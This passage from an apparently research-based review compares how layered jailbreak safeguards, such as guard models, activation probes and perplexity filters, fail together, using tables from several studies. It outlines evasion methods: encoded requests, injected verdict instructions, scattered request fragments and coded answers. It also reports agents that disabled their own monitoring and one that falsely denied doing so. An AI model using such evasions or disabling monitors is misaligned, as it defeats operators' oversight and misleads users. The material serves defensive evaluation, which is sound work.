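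In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that some prompts work on almost any model. They trained 150 small models from 25 different collections of pretraining data, gave them all the same safety training, and measured how often each complied with about 3,200 adversarial prompts. After a correction for sampling noise, the compliance rates of two models with different pretraining data had an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.81 for models from separate training runs on the same data, and 0.98 for models that shared a pretraining run. Most of the variation in which prompts work is therefore common to all the models, though the identical safety training may be part of the reason. The models had no safeguards around them, so the result supports difficulty as a common cause of failure but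 doesn't show how much it affects classifiers.

The August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study looked for pairs of safeguards that still failed together among behaviours of equal difficulty. At first only the two probes did, which suggested that safeguards reading the same activations share a weakness. When the researchers graded every answer five times and took the majority verdict, three pairs failed together. When they set the thresholds on different data, the only pair that did was the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, which have little in common. They withdrew the claim that similar mechanisms had caused the shared failures.

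### Perfect correlation between idle safeguards

For the test on shared prompts, the researchers collected the final prompts from all eight genetic searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model, Vicuna. They then gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard and the undefended model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Harmful answers obtained | φ with the undefended model |
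|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1.000 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Vicuna's own answer came back every time, so both were counted as failing on the 588 prompts that Vicuna answered harmfully and succeeding on the other 212. The undefended model had the same record, so its row is needed to interpret the others. Without it, a reader could take the φ of 1.000 to mean that the two safeguards have identical blind spots.

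Measuring the safeguards in pairs added almost no information beyond comparing each one with the undefended model. In the 18 pairs where at most one safeguard changed how the model generates its answer, φ between the two safeguards was within 0.040 of the lower of their φ values with the undefended model. In the other three pairs, φ was below that value by at most 0.055.

The middle-layer probe shows that a block rate can be misleading. It caught 89 of the 100 behaviours when the researchers sent them as plain requests, but none of the prompts that the genetic search had optimised against it. On Llama-2 it blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, yet its φ with the undefended model was still 0.965 because nearly all of those 514 would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 and had a φ of 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

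Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found the same confusion in tests of image-and-text models. The guardrail produced none, a little under half or nearly all of the refusals that a results table would credit to it, depending on what it could read. The protected model produced the rest.

Attacking each system separately can also make a safeguard look harmful. The genetic search succeeded on 15% of attempts against the undefended Llama-2 and on 50% against the same model behind the aggregator. When the researchers replayed the prompts from one aggregator run on both systems, the rates were 42% for the undefended model and 53% for the aggregator. Most of the original difference arose because the search found better prompts when attacking the aggregator.

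### Attacking the assembled stack

An operator who has tested each safeguard separately can predict how well the stack will perform by counting the behaviours that got past every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on six stacks around Vicuna. Each stack used a unanimity veto, so an attack had to get past every safeguard to succeed.

| Stack | Attacks that succeed | Predicted | Strongest member alone |
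|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The stack of six let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with the predicted 47.3%. All four pairs also did worse than predicted, and none did better than its stronger member alone, so the second safeguard added no measurable protection. On Llama-2, the stack of six let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the predicted 1.3%, while its strongest member alone let through 5.3%.

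The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the members, but luck in the search may explain most of it. Two runs of the genetic search against the undefended Vicuna each succeed on 74% of behaviours. With a φ of 0.620 between them, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. Treating these runs as tests of two different safeguards would give a prediction of 67% for the pair, although no safeguard is in place and the true figure is 74%. This 7-point gap is about the same as the gap for the real pairs. The effect is larger with six runs. If behaviours differ in difficulty as much as the study's statistical model estimates, six runs against the undefended model would all succeed on slightly under half of the behaviours, which is close to the prediction for the six safeguards.

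Either way, the prediction is too optimistic for the operator, so the advice to attack the assembled stack still holds. But these figures are poor evidence that safeguards weaken one another when combined. The stack of six did slightly better than the aggregator, its strongest member, though the 95% intervals overlap (51% to 62% for the stack, 59% to 70% for the aggregator).

Direct attacks can also mislead, because a failed search doesn't prove that no successful prompt exists. In the August version, the search found no prompt that passed all six assembled safeguards, although the predicted success rate was 19%. The revised study set the thresholds on outside data, which made the token-anomaly statistic much more permissive. It also corrected an error that had let searches against different safeguards share the same random numbers. After these changes, the attack succeeded 57% of the time.

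### A different attack, a different best safeguard

The attacker language model could try far fewer candidate prompts per behaviour than the genetic search, typically 24 instead of 720. It succeeded less often against the undefended Vicuna, but much more often against the guard model. The last column of the table gives the share of the 300 attempts on which at least one of the two attacks worked.

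| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker model | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 75% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 77% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 76% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 78% |

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model let through 3% of attacks under the genetic search and 19% under the attacker model. With no safeguard, 22% of the attacker model's attempts succeeded. The guard's benefit against this attack was very small, at least in this comparison, which gives the attacker a head start on every defended model.

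The priming prompt showed the opposite pattern, as it was useless against the genetic search but cut the attacker model's success from 22% to 7%, more than any other safeguard. An operator who ran only the genetic search would have kept the guard model and discarded the priming prompt, the safeguard that best compensates for the guard model's weakness. Correlations measured within one attack can't show that safeguards complement each other in this way. The likelihood filter is an even clearer example, since it blocked none of the genetic search's 100 fluent prompts but all 100 prompts from an older attack that appends a fixed string of characters to the request.

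This supports Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure each type of attack separately. Nobody has attacked the guard model and the priming prompt together, so their joint miss rate is unknown. The priming prompt also causes many false refusals.

The result about pairs did hold for the attacker model. Two runs against the undefended Vicuna correlated at only 0.296 on average, and one of the 15 pairs without the guard model had a correlation above that average, by 0.030.

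### False refusals in the assembled stack

The benchmark pairs its 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. The undefended Vicuna refused 8 of the harmless requests. The guard model and the middle-layer probe each raised the number to 26, and the priming prompt raised it to 39. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues call this kind of effect a safety shift, in which a defence makes a model refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless.

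When the researchers tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The likely cause is interaction between the safeguards. The aggregator scrambles a prompt while the priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Luck in a search can't explain the gap, because there was no search, and all three repetitions gave the same number.

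If the members had refused independently at their measured rates, they would have refused 81 requests in total. The actual total was 60, so they probably refuse many of the same requests. Most of this overlap comes from the eight requests that Vicuna refuses without any safeguard. If every member refuses those eight and its other refusals are independent of the others', the expected total is 68. The safeguards themselves account for only the modest overlap that remains, the difference between 68 and 60.

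The assembled stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set, drawn from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusals. With Llama-2 as the protected model, the stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless request in both sets.

Such a system would be unusable in practice. Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack around Vicuna cut successful attacks from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more than tripled the false refusals. The researchers had set the thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Thresholds that suit ordinary instructions can therefore be far too strict for harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

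### When a safeguard is too strong to measure

The pairs that contain the guard model had the lowest correlations in the study, between 0.014 and 0.110 under the genetic search. These values are low mainly because the guard rarely failed, so they are weak evidence of near-independence.

The guard failed on 3% of behaviours and the likelihood filter on 72%. With miss rates this unequal, φ cannot exceed about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. Every behaviour that got past the guard therefore also got past the filter, even though such a low correlation seems to indicate excellent diversity. Because the guard had only three failures per run, a single behaviour can move φ from its maximum to below zero, which happened in several of the guard's other pairs.

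Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only when safeguards sometimes fail. On Llama-2 it struggled even without a strong safeguard, because the genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours. The three control values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to serve as a standard. After two runs, the researchers had only the 0.504 value, which no pair exceeded. This seemed to confirm the Vicuna result until the third run produced the other two values.

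The grading adds more uncertainty. The automated grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgements and sometimes declined to judge an answer, mostly when the attack had worked. One author labelled 618 mostly difficult answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted 494 as harmful, while the automated graders counted 402, so attack success is probably somewhat higher than reported. With the human labels, the control falls to 0.594 and no pair exceeds it, so the comparison between pairs hardly changes.

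It is harder to judge how the results apply to current systems. Both protected models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. The behaviours come from one benchmark, and every attack is a single message. Models with better safety training and stronger safeguards would probably produce fewer successful attacks, and these statistics stop working when few attacks succeed. A tester could use many more behaviours, or count joint failures directly instead of calculating φ.

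### Pairs of language-model judges

The stack contained only one guard model, so the study can't show whether independently built guard models fail together. The closest comparison was between the two probes, but the researchers trained both on the same data. The early-layer probe was also hardly a safety classifier, because it was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

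*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It tested safeguards that inspect each of an AI agent's actions, such as deleting files or sending data, before the agent carries it out. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four general chat models acting as judges, three from one company and one from another. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked. The study analyzed the safeguards' verdicts directly, so a protected model's own refusals couldn't inflate the correlations.

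The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two judges each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% of the actions got past both of them, almost five times the 1.1% expected with independent failures.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

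n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two independent safeguards give n = 2. Two equally good safeguards that always fail together give n = 1, and the minimum n is somewhat higher when their miss rates differ. For the two judges in the example, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When an escalation to a human reviewer counts as a miss, n was 1.2 to 1.4 for any two judges and 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules plus one judge.

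Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, was worth 1.3 layers when paired with the one from OpenAI. Adding the rules also helped more than adding another judge. Across the four possible groups of three judges, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the group had missed, while the remaining judge caught 22. These totals count an action more than once if several groups missed it.

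The rules' apparent independence has limits. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection they were not written to cover. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every safeguard missed more than half, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang's formal test did not establish independence for any of these pairs. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, difficulty explains part of the correlation between judges. Yang's estimated share ranges from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured and escalations are counted.

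The test did not include an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could easily write an action that matches none of them. The judges were also chat models following the same instructions. Guard models trained separately for the task might share fewer failures, or more if they learned from the same examples.

Testing two strong guard models would take a much larger set of behaviours. If each missed 3% and their failures were independent, about one behaviour in a thousand would get past both, so a benchmark of 100 behaviours would most likely produce no joint failures. If half of each guard's misses were shared, the same benchmark would produce one or two.

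## Tests of guard models from different developers and of mixed production systems

Two recent benchmarks test guard models from many developers on the same harmful examples, and both include far more examples than the 100 behaviours that Alotaibi and Ahmed used. They score each model separately and don't report how many examples all the models missed, but their published figures limit how high or low that number could be.

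### The same attacks against five guard models

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples, which they built from over 150 real safety policies in areas such as finance, law and social media. Each harmful example has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They then attacked five of the strongest models by adding text to the harmful examples, such as a claim that the list of forbidden content had changed, an unrelated puzzle meant to distract the model, or an instruction to give a certain verdict. Automated searches refined the wording using feedback from a model. These attacks work because guard models are language models and often follow instructions in the text they are supposed to judge.

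The test used only examples that all five models flagged before the alteration. This removes disagreements about policy, so any miss must come from the added text. It also leaves out harmful examples that some models missed without any attack.

| Share of altered examples missed | All areas | Finance | Human resources | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 20% | 4% | 35% | 36% |
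| LLM Guard (uses OpenAI's GPT-4o) | 65% | 33% | 86% | 99% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 68% | 42% | 69% | 88% |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 78% | 59% | 96% | 92% |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 93% | 84% | 99% | 97% |
| All five, at most | 20% | 4% | 35% | 36% |
| All five, if independent within each area | 9% | 0.2% | 20% | 28% |
| All five, at least | 1% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The last three rows follow from the individual rates. The share of examples that all five models miss can't exceed the share that the best model misses, which sets the upper limit. The average number of models that miss each example sets the lower limit. For examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, that average was 4.12. If at least one model had caught every example, the average could not exceed 4, so all five models must have missed at least 12% of these examples.

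These limits apply to finished prompts only if every model received the same altered text. If Kang and colleagues refined the text separately for each model, the limits apply to the underlying requests instead, and it may be that no single prompt beat all five models. Either way, they did not search for text that defeats the whole group, and an attacker who searched for such text would probably get closer to the upper limits.

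Multiplying the five overall averages gives an estimate of 6%, but doing the calculation separately for each area gives 9%. The second estimate is higher because some areas, such as human resources and the GDPR, were hard for most of the models, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

WildGuard provides most of the protection in this group, but in some areas it does so by flagging almost everything. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless GDPR examples, so a veto system that included it would be nearly useless for ordinary questions about data protection. In finance, however, it missed only 4% of the attacks while flagging only a few percent of the harmless examples.

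### Encoded requests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, an existing collection that uses ten attack strategies, and the harmless ones came from real conversations with chatbots. Encoding the request, for example with a simple cipher, reduced the models' performance the most.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that flags no harmful items scores 0. Wu and colleagues give exact scores only for the encoding attack class and show the other nine classes in a chart.

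| Guard model | Developer | All prompts | Encoded prompts | Answers to encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | Carnegie Mellon and Allen Institute for AI | 91 | 5 | 30 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 88 | 44 | 6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Alibaba | 88 | 48 | 35 |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | OpenAI | 87 | 15 | 8 |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 86 | 0 | 3 |
| NemotronGuard 8B | NVIDIA | 86 | 29 | 8 |
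| Octopus 14B | Alibaba | 83 | 0 | 18 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | Meta | 73 | 55 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 60 | 47 | 40 |

(The guard model PolyGuard has no connection with Kang and colleagues' benchmark.)

WildGuard resisted added text better than the other models in Kang and colleagues' test, but WildGuard, Octopus and Meta's first LlamaGuard each flagged none of the encoded prompts labelled harmful. A veto system made of these three models, each from a different developer, would therefore have missed all of those prompts. Octopus missed them even though Alibaba had trained it on data from S-Eval, the collection that supplied the harmful prompts.

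Some of the higher scores may reflect indiscriminate flagging. Google's two ShieldGemma models differ in size but have identical scores on every part of the encoded subset, as they would if both had flagged every prompt. If so, flagging everything scores 47 on the encoded prompts. Only four of the 18 models did better, and the best scored 55.

A score of 47 for flagging everything would also mean that only about 31% of the encoded prompts were labelled harmful, although all of them were harmful before encoding. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they probably often failed to decode the prompts too. Like labels based on VirusTotal's verdicts, these labels hide attacks that every model misses. They also penalise a guard model for catching an attack that the labelling models missed.

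Both teams released their test examples, but neither describes releasing each model's classification of each example, which would show directly how many attacks got past every model. Anyone with enough computing power could produce those classifications for the guard models that are free to download, though for encoded prompts they should use the labels of the original requests.

### Groups of guard models

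Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested groups of guards in which any member could block a request. They used five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and allowed each attack several tries. The output guards saw the prompt as well as the answer. The table shows how much of the attacks' original success remained with the guards in place.

| Guards | Success remaining | If independent |
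|---|---|---|
| Best single output guard | 29% | – |
| Best pair of output guards | 16% | 10% |
| All four output guards | 12% | 3% |
| Best single input guard | 20% | – |
| Best pair of input guards | 13% | 9% |
| All four input guards | 5% | 2% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it multiplies averages over different attacks. Still, it suggests that the guards miss many of the same attacks. Adding a second output guard cut the remaining attack success by almost half, but adding a third and fourth cut what was left by only about a quarter in total.

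Stricter filtering alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. The best pair of input guards combines WildGuard with Prompt Guard, a very small model from Meta. Adding Prompt Guard lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 13% without further reducing the measured quality of answers to ordinary requests. But Luo and Han did not count false refusals for single guards, so it's unclear how many more borderline requests the pair refuses.

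False refusals were counted for three recommended guard stacks around two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without guards, neither model refused any of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. WildGuard and Prompt Guard together refused 1.2% of them, and the larger stacks refused 7% to 8%. The pair reduced attack success by 85% to 90%, and the larger stacks reduced it by 92% to 100%.

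Pairing different kinds of guard looked promising. A likelihood filter removed only 19% of attack success when used alone. When Luo and Han added it to Prompt Guard, the remaining attack success fell from 46% to 30%, below the 37% expected if the two were independent. The filter probably caught attacks that Prompt Guard was bad at recognising. However, adding it also lowered the quality score for ordinary answers from 0.8% below normal to 9.1% below.

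Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models and did not adapt them to the guards. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. This limitation matters most for the filter, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's adaptive search produced fluent prompts that a similar filter never blocked. The results therefore show gains only against known attacks.

Other researchers have combined guard models by boosting, in which each new classifier concentrates on the errors of earlier ones, or by applying logical rules to several models' verdicts. Some use a mixture of experts, which weights specialist models differently depending on the input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that these researchers assume their models fail on different inputs because the methods look dissimilar, but do not measure whether the failures differ.

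### One classifier that reads the whole exchange

The AI company Anthropic tests its classifiers by paying outsiders to attack them. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples that language models generate from written rules, which in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older version used an input classifier and an output classifier that received only the model's answer, and both were trained on the same kind of synthetic data.

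Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two methods attackers used against this pair. Some attackers got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and asking the model to reassemble them. Attackers also got past the output classifier by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a reader who had not seen the question. A single request could use both methods.

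Combining methods makes the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The difference suggests that attackers can look for combinations that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the user's message, then checks the answer against that message as the model writes it. Coded language in an answer is easier to recognise alongside the question, and a request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together.

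Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table compares the two systems and two later ones.

| System | Protected model | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
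| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query in the exchange classifier as in the older pair, and the exchange classifier refused fewer real requests. But the vulnerability counts are very small. If the two systems had been equally hard to attack, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

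The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this had much effect, because earlier work at Anthropic found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A bigger problem is that the exchange classifier checks answers with a larger language model than the old output classifier did, which is why it needs more compute. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from reading both sides of the conversation.

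Even so, the attacks show why one classifier that reads more can beat two that each read less. The old output classifier did not see the question, so better training could not have taught it to recognise every code that only the question explains. A second output classifier from another company would have lacked the same information. Before adding classifiers, an operator should therefore check whether the existing ones receive everything they need to recognise an attack. Anthropic did not test an exchange classifier alongside a separate output classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the output classifier would still have helped.

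Running the two exchange classifiers in sequence saves money. A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which makes the final decision. An attack succeeds if it fools either classifier, which is the reverse of a veto. To compensate, Anthropic set a very low threshold for the small classifier, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. The pair had about the same rate of serious vulnerabilities as the single exchange classifier.

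### A probe and a guard model

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether adding a different kind of classifier helps more than adding another of the same kind. They compared three exchange classifiers: a probe that read Claude Sonnet 4's activations at every layer, a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and another guard model about a third that size. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people whose attempts had never been used as training data.

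The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller guard model and slightly more than the larger one. Pairing the probe with the larger guard model gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination, well below that of either alone. The two guard models together cost more to run but did only modestly better than either one alone.

To find out why, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the classifiers' scores, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger guard model than between the two guard models, which fits the explanation that a probe picks up signals that guard models miss.

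The comparison is fairer than most because the researchers set every classifier and combination to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, so the pair's advantage did not come from refusing more of them. However, the probe wrongly flagged more scientific requests than the guard models did, and these requests matter a great deal to the people who make them.

The probe was trained on the same examples as the guard models, with labels from another guard model. Its errors were still more independent, which suggests that reading a different signal can produce some diversity even when the training data is shared. The experiment did not include a probe trained on different data, so it does not measure how much shared data limits that diversity.

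The experiment provides only limited evidence about a veto. The pairs averaged their members' scores, so one member's very low harm score could outweigh the other's moderately high one. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which slightly favours the combinations, though equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair. Rank correlation covers all the scores, whereas a veto depends on how often both members miss the same attack. The attacks were also a fixed collection that nobody had optimised against the pairs.

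Anthropic built both guard models for the same task with the same methods, so they probably had more in common than models from rival companies would. A probe added more than a smaller model related to the existing guard model, but it might not add more than a guard model from another company.

### The final system under attack

Anthropic's final system did face adaptive attacks. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Because the guard model checks only the exchanges the probe sends it, an attacker can succeed by fooling the probe alone, as with the earlier sequence of two classifiers.

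Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

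The system is certainly cheaper, but the evidence that it is harder to attack is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the original pair of classifiers, there would still be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two systems. However, Anthropic had raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and given the later attackers sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made them more effective. The eight questions also changed between tests, so the counts are not strictly comparable.

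Paid testing can also miss vulnerabilities. In the test of the two exchange classifiers in sequence, paid participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. Experts who were not part of the paid testing found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paid participants' result is encouraging, but a well-funded attacker could spend much longer than 1,700 hours.

### Induced refusals and failures outside the classifiers

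A veto also lets an attacker cause false refusals by fooling any one classifier. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made small changes to harmless images so that guard models would flag requests containing them. An attacker could post such images online, and systems would then refuse ordinary requests from people who used them. The attack worked 76% to 86% of the time against the guard model it targeted, but only 1% to 4% of the time against the three other models tested. A majority vote would be protected because the attack rarely fooled the other models, but under a veto each additional classifier gives the attacker another target. The method requires access to the targeted model's weights, so it mainly threatens systems that use guard models anyone can download.

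Classifiers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to how accurately they classify. While testing its own classifiers, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if a configuration error keeps it from working. A test that feeds prompts directly to each classifier would not reveal such an error, which is another reason to test the assembled system.

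AI agents that can change software may be able to switch off their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team in October, having treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress them. Another removed a program's connection to its monitor while copying the design of a different program, then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. If several classifiers receive their data through one connection, an agent with permission to remove it can stop them all at once, however different their methods are.

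## How shared training data and similar models produce shared errors

In Wu and colleagues' tests, WildGuard and Meta's first LlamaGuard flagged none of the encoded prompts labelled harmful, although they come from different developers and started from different base models. A base model is the general-purpose language model that a developer trains further to make a guard model. Developers working independently can still use the same public examples, take labels from the same larger model, adopt the same definition of harm or start from the same base model. Even unrelated base models may process text in similar ways, because their developers trained them on similar text.

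### Where open guard models come from

Developers of guard models mostly use the same method. They collect prompts and answers, label each one safe or unsafe, and train a base model to reproduce the labels. The table compares six open guard models. Five rows come from the developers' own reports: Inan, Upasani and colleagues' *Llama Guard* (2023), Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues' *Granite Guardian* (2024), the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The row on Meta's Llama Guard 4 comes from NVIDIA, which hosts the model, and the labelling method in that row comes from NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

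| Guard model | Base model | Training examples | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2 7B | About 10,500, with prompts from HH-RLHF and answers from a Llama model | Meta's own specialists in attacking models |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Gemma 2 | 10,500, mostly from Gemini, some from HH-RLHF | Majority of three human raters |
| Granite Guardian (IBM, 2024) | Granite 3.0 | Prompts from HH-RLHF and Mixtral, with answers from Granite and Mixtral models | Three people each for about 10,000 examples |
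| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | Pruned Llama 4 Scout | Llama Guard 3's data, plus new examples | People |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen3 | 1.19 million, from people and language models | Mostly a vote among Qwen models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | gpt-oss | Not stated | Not stated |

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is a public collection of conversations between people and an AI model, with human judgements of how harmless the model's answers were. Meta, Google and IBM all used its prompts. Wu and colleagues list Llama Guard 4's data as in-house, but that model reuses Llama Guard 3's data, which they trace partly to HH-RLHF. An operator checking whether two guard models share training data therefore has to trace that data back through earlier versions.

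The overlap is smaller than it may appear from the table. HH-RLHF supplied all of Llama Guard's prompts but only about a tenth of the raw material for ShieldGemma. Each company also had its own people label the examples, so the models share topics and ways of asking more than judgements. Still, HH-RLHF predates most current methods of attacking language models, so a developer who relied on it alone would have few examples of them.

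IBM filled this gap with synthetic attacks. Padhi and colleagues collected 24 strategies for disguising harmful requests, such as splitting a request into pieces, from published lists. They then had Mixtral models rewrite harmful requests using these strategies. They also adapted the WildGuard developers' instructions for generating harmless requests that look harmful. Two guard models can therefore learn the same disguises without sharing any training examples, and both will miss the disguises that the published lists leave out.

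A developer can instead vary the models that generate the training data. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a guard model whose training examples came from 74 open language models. This probably makes the wording more varied. But all 74 received the same instructions and definitions of risk, so a kind of attack that the definitions omit could still be missing from the examples.

The choice of which examples to label can also pass on a base model's blind spots. Google started with 134,000 examples and kept 15,000 for training and testing, favouring those that an earlier Gemma model classified with low confidence. It kept only a tenth of the examples that Gemma classified confidently. An attack that Gemma confidently misclassified as harmless was therefore less likely to reach the human raters.

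### Labels and definitions of harm

The Qwen Team used language models for most of its labelling. Several Qwen models voted on each example, and another Qwen model then helped correct errors. The labels matched human judgements well, with an F1 score above 90 on a small human-labelled set. But if all the Qwen models fail to recognise an encoded request, the vote labels it safe and the guard model learns to allow it.

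Guard models from different companies can inherit the same errors if their developers rely on the same outside model. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checks the training examples and discards those whose labels and explanations don't match. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists other safety classifiers whose training data came from GPT-4.

But a model does not copy every error in its labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. They examined test questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model still answered 72% of these correctly, so it copied at most 28% of the errors. The training method gave weight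 to the larger model's own confidence, which probably reduced copying, so ordinary training might pass on more errors.

Safety classifiers differ more in their definitions of harm than in their training data. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each have six categories, while Qwen3Guard has nine, including politically sensitive topics. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen, mostly from a standard list by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Qwen Team says these differences lead to conflicting labels. Operators can reduce the conflict by supplying their own policy to classifiers that allow it. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input each time it classifies a text, and operators can add new categories to Llama Guard's instructions.

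But a common policy also gives all the classifiers the same omissions. None of ShieldGemma's six categories clearly covers fraud, for example.

### Shared base models

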